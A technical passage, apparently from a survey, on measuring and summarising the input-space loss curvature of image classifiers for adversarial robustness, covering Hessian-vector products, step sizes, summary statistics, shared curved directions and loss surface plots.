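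*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists four ways to compute *Hv* by combining forward and reverse mode. Three give the whole product at once. The fourth, forward mode applied twice, gives one entry at a time, so the number of passes grows with the number of pixels. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) recommends taking the derivative along *v* in forward mode and then the gradient of the result in reverse mode, and credits this method to Pearlmutter (1994).

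*Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) notes that the computation needed for a full Hessian grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while one Hessian-vector product needs a fixed multiple of the computation for the function itself. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts that multiple at about 12 function evaluations. *Rod Flow* (2026), which concerns Hessians over the weights, says the forward-over-reverse method takes about twice as much computation as a gradient. In *On the Promise of the Stochastic Generalized Gauss-Newton Method for Training DNNs* (2020), a forward-mode derivative takes at most two evaluations and a reverse-mode derivative at most three. Multiplying these gives at most six evaluations for forward over reverse, or two gradients, which agrees with *Rod Flow*. Reverse mode also has to store intermediate results from every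 layer, so memory may limit the batch size before computing time does.

The other way is to subtract two gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hv)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h},$$

where *h* is the step size. The gradient at *x* is the same for every *v*, so each further product takes one backward pass. If the loss is smooth, the right side is exactly the average of *Hv* over the line from *x* to *x* + *hv*. A larger *h* therefore averages the curvature over a longer line. Subtracting the gradient at *x* − *hv* instead, and dividing by 2*h*, centres the line on the image but takes two new backward passes per product.

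### From products to measures

Power iteration estimates the Hessian's spectral norm. It starts with any vector of length one, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each product stretches the vector most along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue, until that direction dominates. For example, the Hessian with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) has eigenvalues 8 and 2. Starting from (1, 0), the first three products have lengths 5.83, 7.78 and 7.99. No product can be longer than the spectral norm, which is 8 here, so stopping early underestimates it.

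If the dominant eigenvalue is negative, power iteration finds the spectral norm *s* but not the top eigenvalue ν. In that case, $v^\top Hv$ is negative at the end of the run. A second run with *Hv* + *sv* in place of *Hv* converges to ν + *s*, because adding *s* to every eigenvalue makes them all non-negative. This run usually needs more iterations, since the shifted eigenvalues are closer together relative to their size.

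The standard method for estimating the trace and the Frobenius norm uses random probes, which are vectors *z* with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $z^\top Hz$ over many probes approaches the trace, and the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ approaches the squared Frobenius norm. The pseudocode below computes both from the same probes.

```
g0 = gradient(x)                          # 1 backward pass, then reused

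product(v):                               # v has length 1
    return (gradient(x + h*v) - g0) / h   # 1 backward pass

spectral_norm(T):
    v = random vector of length 1
    repeat T times:
        w = product(v)
        s = length(w)
        if s == 0: return 0
        v = w / s
    return s

trace_and_frobenius(m):
    a = 0
    b = 0
    repeat m times:
        z = random vector with standard normal entries
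        w = length(z) * product(z / length(z))
        a = a + dot(z, w) / m
        b = b + dot(w, w) / m
    return a, sqrt(b)
```

The probe code rescales *z* before taking the step. A probe drawn from a standard normal distribution for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55, so without rescaling the step would be about 55 times as long as in power iteration, and the two estimates would measure curvature over different distances.

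The table gives the number of backward passes for one CIFAR-10 image, using one-sided gradient differences. The 20 power iterations are illustrative, while the 100 probes and 50 search steps come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues.

| Measure | Setting | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature along one chosen direction | 1 product | 2 |
| Spectral norm or normalised curvature | 20 iterations | 21 |
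| Top eigenvalue, if a second run is necessary | 20 + 20 iterations | 41 |
| Local linearity error, maximum | 50 search steps | 51 |
| Trace and Frobenius norm | 100 probes | 101 |
| Full curvature profile | 3,072 products | 3,073 |

Measuring the spectral norm in this way takes about as much computation as a 20-step PGD attack. A full profile takes about 150 times as much, and for an ImageNet image it would require 150,529 backward passes. After computing all the columns, one still has to find the eigenvalues. With a finite *h*, the columns may not form a symmetric matrix, but averaging the matrix with its transpose restores the symmetry.

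Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the option that needs the least computation in their training penalty, a single Hessian-vector product along the sign of the gradient. They choose this direction because the gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature. The estimated Frobenius norm of the Hessian also fell during training with this penalty, which supports using the single direction as a stand-in for overall curvature on those networks.

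Starting power iteration from the gradient saves time for the same reason, but it can bias a comparison between networks. Suppose the Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue and the gradient's alignment with its eigenvector is 0.43, the average that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for a normally trained network. The first Hessian-vector product then gives 43% of the true norm, compared with 90% at the average alignment of 0.90 they found after adversarial fine-tuning. A single iteration would understate the ratio of the first network's norm to the second's by about half. A second iteration removes this error when there is only one non-zero eigenvalue, but not when several eigenvalues have similar sizes.

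*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* measured normalised curvature along the path of an attack, using two iterations starting from the gradient. At the unperturbed images, a network trained with a gradient penalty had slightly higher curvature than an adversarially trained one. An earlier measurement with more iterations and more images gave the opposite order, with averages of 2.15 for the gradient-penalty network and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one. The change in sample or in number of iterations could explain the reversal, and the difference is too small to mean much.

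Each update in the search for the local linearity error resembles a power iteration with a finite-difference step as long as the perturbation. The gradient of the error with respect to δ is, up to sign, $\nabla\ell(x+\delta)-\nabla\ell(x)$, the same difference that approximates *H*δ. This difference is zero at δ = 0, so the search has to start from a random point.

Random probes give noisy estimates. If one eigenvalue dominates, the estimate of the squared Frobenius norm from *m* normal probes has a relative standard deviation of √(2/*m*), or 14% for 100 probes. With 100 probes, the norm itself is accurate to about 7%. The squared lengths should be averaged before taking the root, because averaging the lengths would give a value about 20% too low in this case. A trace estimate can be much noisier relative to the size of the trace. For eigenvalues of 8 and −8, the estimate from a single probe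 has a standard deviation of 16, while the true trace is zero.

### The step size and ReLU networks

To separate the curvature that cross-entropy adds from the curvature of the logits, let *J* be the matrix of the logits' gradients with respect to the input, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2 z_k.$$

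The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is the sum of two parts. One is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which comes from the softmax and the logarithm. The other part comes from the second derivatives of the logits, and in a ReLU network it is zero almost everywhere because the logits are piecewise linear in the input.

For the loss of a piecewise-linear network, automatic differentiation gives only the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues and, with ten classes, at most nine positive ones. It leaves out every change of slope between the linear pieces. Qin and colleagues point out that the Gauss-Newton matrix often works better than the exact Hessian in optimisation, perhaps because it approximates the loss better over larger distances. That experience comes mostly from optimising weights, and it doesn't establish that the changes of slope are unimportant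 for an attack on the input.

The step size *h* determines the result, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a function has a slope of 1 up to a kink 0.01 from the image, and a slope of 3 beyond it. The formula gives zero curvature for a step shorter than 0.01 and 2/*h* for a longer one, because the slope changes by 2 at the kink.

The alternative is to replace the ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^{\beta u})/\beta$, which rounds off the kink over a width of roughly $1/\beta$. Its second derivative is defined everywhere and is largest at $u=0$, where it equals $\beta/4$. The table gives the results of both methods for the example image.

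| Step size *h* | Curvature from gradient difference | Softplus β | Exact curvature with softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In both methods the researcher chooses a length, either *h* or 1/β, and depending on that choice the measured curvature of the same function can range from zero to 100. A real network has many kinks, and if a step crosses a large number of them, their combined effect can change little with *h*. The researcher can check whether this happens by repeating the measurement at several step sizes.

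Srinivas and colleagues trained their baseline networks with softplus at β = 1,000 to imitate ReLU while keeping second derivatives well defined. At that setting softplus differs from ReLU by at most 0.0007 per unit, but the exact curvature varies greatly over short distances, from 0.09 at the image to 500 at the kink in the example. In a network, β applies to each unit's input, not to the pixels, so the bend's width in pixel values also depends on the weights of the earlier layers.

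Gradient differences have the advantage of measuring the original network. Replacing a trained network's activations changes the network, sometimes drastically. When *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with the smooth activations GeLU and SiLU, accuracy fell to 0% and the network needed retraining. A steep softplus is much closer to ReLU, but one should still check that accuracy and robust accuracy stay the same after the swap.

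The same work found that kinks also affect training. A ResNet-50 trained with a penalty on the gradient's length reached a robust accuracy of 6.8% with ReLU and 30.0% with GeLU, under AutoAttack at 4/255. With adversarial training, the figures were 31.6% and 32.6%. Training with a gradient penalty requires second derivatives, and a ReLU's second derivatives carry no information about its kink, which plausibly explains the large gap between ReLU and GeLU under the penalty.

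Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite *h* because curvature at an infinitesimal scale may be irrelevant to an attack. Their penalty on CIFAR-10 used *h* = 1.5 along a direction of length one, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, this step changes each one by 0.027, less than a hundredth of the change of 4 that the attacks in their first experiment allowed. Someone who copies *h* = 1.5 but uses pixel values from 0 to 1 would measure curvature over a distance 255 times too long, changing each value by 6.9/255, which is close to the usual attack budget of 8/255.

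Very small steps fail because computers round numbers. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and *h* = 10⁻⁶, an evenly spread step moves each value by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. In single precision, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so every pixel value in that range rounds back to where it was. The formula also divides rounding errors in the gradients by *h*, so their effect grows in proportion to 1/*h*. The result for an isolated kink grows at the same rate until the step is too small to reach it. Repeating the calculation in double precision shows which is responsible, because it reduces the rounding error and leaves the kink's effect unchanged.

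### What to state with a curvature value

A curvature value is hard to interpret without knowing which function the researcher differentiated. A single logit is a poor choice, because adding the same function of the input to all the logits can change each logit's Hessian but leaves every probability the same. The loss and the differences between logits don't have this problem.

Low logit curvature doesn't guarantee low loss curvature. A linear classifier's logits have no curvature, but in the two-class case its loss has a normalised curvature of $p\|w\|$. This is a counterexample to Srinivas and colleagues' claim that the loss's normalised curvature is smaller than the logits'. Their method controls the curvature of the layers, which limits the loss's curvature only if the logits' slopes are limited too.

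At misclassified images, the normalised curvature depends on whether the loss is computed with the true label or the predicted one. In the linear two-class model, the Hessian of the loss is the same for both labels, but the gradient differs. If the true class has a probability of 0.01, the normalised curvature is $0.01\|w\|$ with the true label and $0.99\|w\|$ with the predicted one. The bounds on the radius apply only to correctly classified images, where the two labels agree.

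Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the gradient's length by 255, the Hessian's norms by 65,025 and the normalised curvature by 255. Many programs also standardise images by dividing by the standard deviation of the pixel values, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet images on the 0–1 scale. The Hessian norm is about 20 times smaller with respect to the standardised values than with respect to the original ones.

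Most mistakes in these choices leave a recognisable pattern:

| Choice to state | How a mistake shows itself |
|---|---|
| Loss, logit or logit difference | Exact differentiation gives zero at every image for a ReLU network's logits |
| True or predicted label | Results differ from a reference only at misclassified images |
| Pixel scale | The Hessian norm is wrong by the square of the gradient's factor |
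| Sum or mean over the batch | Gradient and Hessian norms change with the batch size, but their ratio doesn't |
| Spectral or Frobenius norm | The value is too high or too low by a factor of up to 55 on CIFAR-10 |
| Step size *h* and length of the direction | The result changes when *h* is half or twice as large |
| Number of power iterations | The estimate keeps rising with further iterations |
| Number of random probes | Two runs with different random numbers disagree |
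| Numerical precision | Double precision changes the result, especially at small *h* |

Single precision also causes errors when predictions are very confident, whatever the step size. If the true class's logit leads the others by more than about 17, its probability rounds to 1, and the computed gradient loses that class's contribution. Any ratio with that gradient in the denominator is then unreliable. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, causes errors if it is still in training mode, because it then uses statistics from the whole batch. An image's loss and measured curvature therefore depend on the other images in the batch.

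"Curvature" can also refer to quantities that don't involve the loss. Some researchers follow a network's internal activations as the input changes step by step, for example from one video frame to the next, and measure how sharply the path turns. Others connect each data point to its nearest neighbours and calculate the curvature of the resulting graph from how much adjacent neighbourhoods overlap. Neither of these values can replace ν in the bounds, and the curvature of the decision boundary can't either. Singla and colleagues also use the term for the largest second derivative of an activation function or, for a ReLU variant with a kink, the difference between the slopes on its two sides. This value describes only the activation function and is the same for every image.

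## Summarising curvature over many inputs

To summarise curvature over a dataset, researchers choose which images to measure it on and which statistic to report, such as the mean or the median. Either choice can change which of two networks appears to have lower curvature.

### Two networks with the same mean curvature

For images with a slope of 1 and a loss margin of 0.5, as before, the lower bound on the robustness radius is 0.50 at a curvature of 0, 0.23 at 10 and 0.09 at 100. This example assumes that the bounds equal the true radii, which holds if the loss is quadratic and the gradient points along the top eigenvector. Network A has a curvature of 10 at every image. Network B has a curvature of 0 at 90% of images and 100 at the other 10%.

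| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean curvature | 10 | 10 |
| Median curvature | 10 | 0 |
| 95th percentile of curvature | 10 | 100 |
| Maximum curvature | 10 | 100 |
| Mean robustness radius | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 | 100% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 | 0% | 90% |

A is more robust at a budget of 0.2, but B is more robust at 0.3, so no single curvature statistic can rank them correctly at both budgets. B ranks as more robust by the median, and A by the 95th percentile and the maximum.

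Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the mean distance to the decision boundary as an alternative to robust accuracy. By that measure B is twice as robust as A, even though more of its images fail at 0.2. The radius falls steeply as curvature rises from zero and then levels off, so B's many flat images raise its mean radius more than its few sharply curved ones lower it. With this slope and margin, 0.23 is the lowest mean radius possible for a mean curvature of 10.

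A better statistic for robust accuracy is the share of images whose curvature stays below a threshold. For a budget ε, the threshold is the curvature at which the radius equals ε:

$$\nu_\varepsilon=\frac{2\,(c-\|g\|\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This gives a curvature threshold of 15 at a budget of 0.2 and 4.4 at 0.3. All of A's images are below the first threshold and none are below the second, whereas 90% of B's images are below both. The mean alone puts only a weak bound on these shares. If curvature is never negative and averages 10, at most two thirds of the images can have a curvature of 15 or more, so robust accuracy at 0.2 is at least one third. At 0.3 the mean is above the threshold, so it gives no lower bound above zero.

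Real images also differ in slope and margin, so each has its own threshold. It's therefore more informative to calculate the lower bound on the radius at each image and report how the bounds are distributed. The share of images with a bound above ε then estimates robust accuracy from slope, curvature and margin together, although it still relies on the quadratic approximation.

### Which images to measure

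Curvature is usually measured on test images, because training can make the loss unusually flat around the training images. Whether to include misclassified images is harder to decide, because the bounds on the radius don't apply to them and their gradients and curvatures can be very different from those of correctly classified images.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* shows how much this matters for the slope. It measured the ℓ₁ norm of the input gradient at 10,000 ImageNet validation images and split them by whether a ten-step PGD attack succeeded. Swin-B and Swin-L are the base and large versions of an image classification transformer.

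| Network and training | Robust accuracy under PGD | Mean gradient norm, all images | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.25% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 39.98% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 2.77% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 59.25% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 2.07% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
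| Swin-L, adversarial | 61.33% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The gradient was much smaller for images where the attack failed. But the averages for the two groups combine to give the overall mean only if the "succeeded" group includes images that the network already misclassified before the attack. These make up about 57% of that group for the adversarially trained Swin-B, which has a clean accuracy of 76.86%. Cross-entropy gives misclassified images large gradients almost automatically. In a two-class linear model, the gradient is 99 times as large when the true class has a probability of 0.01 as when it has a probability of 0.99.

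In the adversarially trained Swin network, the distribution of gradient norms had two peaks, mostly because the misclassified images clustered at large values. The mean lies between the peaks and describes neither group well. It also partly duplicates accuracy. The mean gradient norms of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and Swin-B differ by 19.4. If the ResNet-50 kept its own group means but had Swin-B's share of successful attacks, its overall mean would be 42.4, so about three quarters of the difference comes from the share of images in each group rather than the gradients within the groups.

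The 0.03 for the ordinary ResNet-50 comes from only 25 images, and those images weren't robust. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to zero, so it must have succeeded on all 25. PGD probably failed on them because it had almost no gradient to follow. Splitting images by attack outcome can therefore put vulnerable images in the robust group if the attack is weak.

Leaving out misclassified images causes a different problem when two networks make different mistakes. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76% of the images correctly and the adversarially trained one 64%. If each network's average covers only the images that network classifies correctly, the adversarially trained network's average leaves out more of the difficult images and may look better for that reason. Using only the images that both networks classify correctly avoids this, as long as the report also gives the number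 of images left.

Class balance matters most in small samples. Among 100 random CIFAR-10 images, any one class will typically have between 4 and 16. A random sample of 3,200 images from ImageNet's validation set has about three per class and misses nearly 40 of the 1,000 classes. In their study of decision boundaries, Paiton and colleagues used 50 images with evenly distributed labels. An even distribution removes the sampling error that comes from differences between classes. If the classes differ in size in the full dataset, the average must then weight each class by its share of that dataset.

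### Heavy tails on ImageNet

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* also measured curvature at 3,200 ImageNet validation images for three Swin networks. The table gives the mean of each quantity, followed by its standard deviation across images.

| Training | Gradient length | Spectral norm of Hessian | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 ± 93.8 | 10⁶ ± 10⁷ | 10⁴ ± 10⁵ |
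| Gradient penalty | 0.31 ± 0.67 | 0.79 ± 3.25 | 2.15 ± 1.72 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 ± 0.44 | 0.75 ± 1.71 | 2.17 ± 1.83 |

For the ordinary network, the standard deviation of the curvature is about ten times the mean. Since a norm can't be negative, this is possible only if a small share of images has values far above the rest. If the logarithm of the curvature followed a normal distribution, for example, the median would be a tenth of the mean, only 14% of images would be above the mean, and the top 1% would contribute about 43% of the total.

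Robust training reduced this spread as well as the mean. For both robust networks, the normalised curvature varied much less, relative to its mean, than the Hessian norm did, because images with a large Hessian norm tended to have a large gradient too. The study suggests that the extreme spread may be specific to ImageNet, since Srinivas and colleagues didn't find it on smaller datasets, though the much larger transformer could also be responsible.

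With tails this heavy, the median describes a typical image better than the mean does. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) used medians for the class scores of networks under perturbation and added the 30th and 70th percentiles to show the spread. A few extreme images have little effect on these three values. But the extreme images may be the ones on which the network fails, so a robustness measurement should also include upper percentiles such as the 90th and 99th.

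Another option is to average logarithms. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* did this for the local linearity error, estimated from random perturbations at 10,000 images:

| Training | Mean error | Geometric mean, from the average logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gradient penalty | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Adversarial | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

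The ordinary network's mean error is about 130 times its geometric mean, so the two columns reflect very different images. Both columns rank the three networks in the same order. The drawback of the logarithm is that a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ counts as much as one from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², although the first rise is almost certainly too small to matter to an attacker.

### How uncertain the summary is

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation across images divided by the square root of the number of images. It describes how much the mean would vary between random samples, whereas the standard deviation describes the spread of curvature across individual images. Papers use the ± sign and error bars for both. Paiton and colleagues' error bars, for example, show standard deviations across images, and standard error bars for 50 images would be about a seventh as long.

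For the 3,200 ImageNet images, the standard errors of the normalised curvature are 0.030 for the gradient penalty and 0.032 for adversarial training. The two means differ by 0.02. If the samples were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 0.044, so the difference is too small to show which network has the higher average. For the ordinary network, the standard error is roughly 18% of the mean, which is small compared with the more than thousandfold difference between its mean and those of the robust networks.

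When both networks are measured on the same images, it's better to subtract their curvature values image by image and compute the standard error of the differences. Images that are difficult for one network are often difficult for the other, and subtraction removes this shared variation.

Medians, percentiles and ratios have no equally simple formula, but the bootstrap works for most of them. It involves drawing *n* images at random with replacement from a sample of *n*, recalculating the statistic, and repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. A comparison of two networks has to use the same redrawn images for both in each repetition.

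Neither method can account for extreme images missing from the sample. A random sample of ten images for network B above has a 35% chance of including none with a curvature of 100. The measured mean, its standard error and the bootstrap interval are then all zero, although the true mean is 10.

Estimating the mean takes a much larger sample when extreme curvatures are rarer. Suppose a network has a curvature of 10,000 at one image in a thousand and zero at the rest, so its mean is again 10. In a random sample of 1,000 images, the measured mean is 0 with a probability of 37%, 10 with a probability of 37%, and 20 or more otherwise. The images that make the mean so unstable have almost no effect on robust accuracy, which is 99.9% at a budget of 0.3 if the slope and margin are as before.

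The error of a percentile is easier to control. In a sample of 100 images, the measured median will usually be between the true 40th and 60th percentiles, and the measured 95th percentile between about the true 91st and 99th. These ranges don't depend on how extreme the largest values are. The maximum is much less reliable, because it tends to rise as the sample grows. A sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing no image from the top 1% of the distribution. Two maxima are therefore comparable only if the samples have the same size, and even a large sample can't establish that a network is robust at every input.

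All of these errors are for a single fixed network. A second network with the same architecture and training method but a different random initialisation could have a different mean curvature, and measuring the first network on more images won't reveal the difference. Comparing training methods therefore requires several networks per method.

### The mean of ratios and the ratio of means

One can average normalised curvature either by calculating the ratio of Hessian norm to gradient length at each image and averaging the ratios, or by dividing the average Hessian norm by the average gradient length. For example, if two images have gradient lengths of 1 and 0.01 and Hessian norms of 10 and 1, their ratios are 10 and 100, with a mean of 55. The ratio of the means is 5.5/0.505, or about 10.9.

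The second method is also an average of the individual ratios, but it weights each image by the length of its gradient:

$$\frac{\sum_i \|H_i\|}{\sum_i \|g_i\|}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{C}(x_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\|g_i\|}{\sum_j \|g_j\|}.$$

The first method averages each image's ratio of curvature to gradient norm. It counts all images equally, but one image with a gradient close to zero can have a very large ratio and distort the mean. In the second method, images with steep losses dominate the result, and these images are often misclassified.

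On ImageNet, the order of the two robust networks depends on which average is used. The mean of the ratios is 2.15 for the gradient penalty and 2.17 for adversarial training, while the mean Hessian norm divided by the mean gradient length is about 2.5 and 2.4, respectively. Both differences are small enough to be sampling error, so neither order is reliable. The ratio of means is higher than the mean of ratios for both networks, which indicates that images with larger gradients also tended to have higher normalised curvature.

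The lower bound on the radius uses each image's own ratio, so for robustness it makes more sense to calculate the ratios before summarising them over the dataset. Their median is less sensitive than their mean to images with almost no gradient.

### Average curvature profiles

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged whole curvature profiles instead of a single number per image. They used 100 random test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, to compare ResNet-18 networks before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lasted 20 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN. It used adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as a flat surface and steps towards it.

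On both datasets, fine-tuning strongly reduced the few large eigenvalues that dominated the average profiles. Many eigenvalues were near zero, so the loss hardly curved in most directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use this to explain why random noise rarely changes a prediction.

A hundred images are enough to detect a large change in curvature, but the average profile doesn't show how much the change varies between images. A high average for the top eigenvalue could come from moderately high values at all 100 images or from very high values at a few. Plotting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each eigenvalue would distinguish these cases without further gradient computations.

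### Whether images share their curved directions

An average curvature profile combines eigenvalues that belong to different directions. It averages the largest eigenvalue at one image with the largest at another, even if their eigenvectors are perpendicular. This discards information about universal perturbations, each of which changes the network's predictions for most images.

Suppose that each of 100 images has a margin of 0.5, no slope, and a curvature of 10 along one direction and zero along all others. Each robustness radius is then 0.32. If the curved direction is the same for all the images, one perturbation of length 0.32 changes all 100 predictions. If the curved directions are perpendicular to one another, a single perturbation needs a component of 0.32 along each of them to change all 100 predictions, so its length must be 3.2. Every statistic based on each image's eigenvalues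 is the same in both cases. Robust accuracy is also the same, because an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image, and each needs a length of only 0.32.

Averaging the Hessians before finding the eigenvalues separates the two cases. The top eigenvalue of the mean Hessian is 10 if the images share a direction and 0.1 if their directions are perpendicular. The mean Hessian does not have to be stored, because its product with a vector *v* is the average of the images' products *Hv*. Twenty power iterations over 100 images take about 2,100 backward passes, the same as measuring the spectral norm separately at each image. However, upward curvature at some images can cancel downward curvature at others. Averaging the squared Hessians prevents this, but takes twice as many products and loses the sign of the curvature.

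Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, used an average Hessian to look for decision-boundary curvature shared across inputs. For LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network, they moved each of 100 training images to the nearest boundary point and calculated the Hessian there of the difference between the two classes' scores. They restricted these Hessians to directions along the boundary, averaged them, and kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

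To check whether other images shared these directions, they measured boundary curvature near 1,000 validation images. As long as they kept only a few eigenvectors, the average curvature along random combinations of them was clearly positive, meaning that the boundary bent towards the images. Random combinations also worked as universal perturbations, changing the predictions for nearly 85% of validation images. They were a fifth as long as random noise must be to change the predictions for most images. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

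The same work includes a theorem that explains why shared curvature makes this possible. Suppose every image is at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and the boundary has a curvature of at least κ along most directions in a shared subspace with *m* dimensions. Then there is a perturbation of length at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

that changes the prediction for a share of roughly 1 − δ of the images. With κ = 0.25, *m* = 100 and δ = 0.1, this length is about 3. Random noise would need a length that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

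For the network in the 2017 experiment, shared curvature contributed something to the result that shared slopes alone didn't. Slopes were a possible explanation because, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note, the directions perpendicular to the boundary are also strongly correlated between images. But random perturbations from the subspace of those directions had a lower success rate than those from the curved subspace.

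*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found a similar pattern in LeNet and NiN. The boundary was almost flat along most directions, and the most curved shared directions looked like small patches of stripes. Jetley and colleagues averaged the Hessian separately for each class, over points on the boundary between that class and the others. Steps along the most positively curved directions moved images into the class, largely regardless of what the images showed, and steps along the most negatively curved directions moved images out of it. Steps along flat directions had almost no effect.

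Because the curved directions depend on the class, a mean Hessian from an unbalanced sample will favour the directions of the most common classes. Jetley and colleagues also found that networks could often classify images from their components along a few highly curved directions. Removing these directions to prevent attacks would therefore also reduce accuracy.

These three studies measured the curvature of the decision boundary, so their result may not hold exactly for the loss at unperturbed images. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the directions in which the loss curves as also aligned across images. For example, in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026), after an attacker had added a fixed pattern to enough training images, the pattern was visible in the top eigenvector of the loss's input Hessian.

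## What a surface plot of one input shows

A surface plot shows the loss around one image as a landscape, with height representing the loss. Many papers on robustness include one because readers can read it at a glance. But the plot covers only two of the 3,072 independent directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change, and its shape depends on the image, directions and scales the researcher chooses.

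### How to make one

Choose an image *x* and two directions α and β, keep the weights fixed, and compute

$$V(i,j)=\ell(x+i\alpha+j\beta)$$

at every point (*i*, *j*) of a grid. The unperturbed image is at (0, 0). A 50 × 50 grid takes 2,500 evaluations of the loss. Researchers first used such plots for the loss over the weights, as in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017).

These plots most commonly use the input gradient as one direction and a random vector as the other. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* plots the loss this way on a grid from 0 to 8/255 along each axis. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes the random vector perpendicular to the gradient and centres the grid on an adversarial example instead of the original image. It also plots the predicted class at each point, which can't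 be read from the loss alone. Some plots use only one direction. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) plots curves along a random Gaussian direction, with height given by a loss that compares the network's explanations of two images.

An axis label is ambiguous unless the researcher states the norm. An axis that runs to 8/255 ends at Euclidean distance 1.74 from the image if the direction is the sign of the gradient, but at 0.03 if the direction has Euclidean length one. If both directions are sign vectors, the far corner of the plot is outside the ℓ∞ budget, because about half of the pixel values there have moved by 16/255.

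Some grid points may also have pixel values below black or above white. Clipping these values to the valid range bends the plane, so the axes no longer have the angles or lengths that the plot suggests. Paiton and colleagues tested two earlier methods that rely on perpendicular directions and found that, on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. In their own plots, they shade the region outside the valid range instead of clipping.

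### Peaks, cliffs and plateaus

*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two ResNets with the same architecture and about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attack at 8/255, the normally trained network had 0.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 44.71%. Both networks' losses had a wide, flat minimum when plotted over the weights. When plotted over the input, the normally trained network's loss had a narrow, steep-sided valley around the image, while the adversarially trained network's valley was wide and shallow.

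The weight-space plots look similar, but this is weak evidence that the two landscapes were similar, because plots along random directions could easily miss a rise in a few eigenvalues, such as the one Liu and colleagues found for the adversarial loss.

Yu and colleagues also replaced the loss with the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

$$S(x)=z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k.$$

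The plotted value is positive where the prediction is right and zero on the decision boundary, so the zero contour shows where the prediction changes. One axis of each plot was a random direction, and the other was either a second random direction or the step of one of three gradient attacks. The boundary was far from the image along the random direction but sometimes less than 1/255 away along the attack directions.

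Yu and colleagues (2019) found a plateau in the loss surface around an MNIST image and a similar one on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the ordinary networks' surfaces had sharp peaks and steep drops instead. The same paper also proposes a numerical robustness score.

A peak can look sharp because its sides are steep, even if it has little curvature. The 2018 work includes averages over 100 MNIST images that suggest this was partly the case. The ℓ₁ norm of the gradient was about 500 for the ordinary network and 50 for the adversarially trained one, a tenfold difference. The corresponding norm of the Hessian was 1.26 and 0.53, which is a factor of only 2.4. (The second comparison needs caution, because the exact Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero almost everywhere.)

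Papers still use these plots in much the same way. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* compares the loss surfaces of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. Both networks were trained with single-step attacks, and one also used the paper's new loss. The network trained with the new loss has a much flatter surface and higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (41.5% compared with 37.2%). Because a single image gives only a limited view of the dataset, the paper also reports the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian averaged over 1,000 test images. This average was generally smaller with the new loss too.

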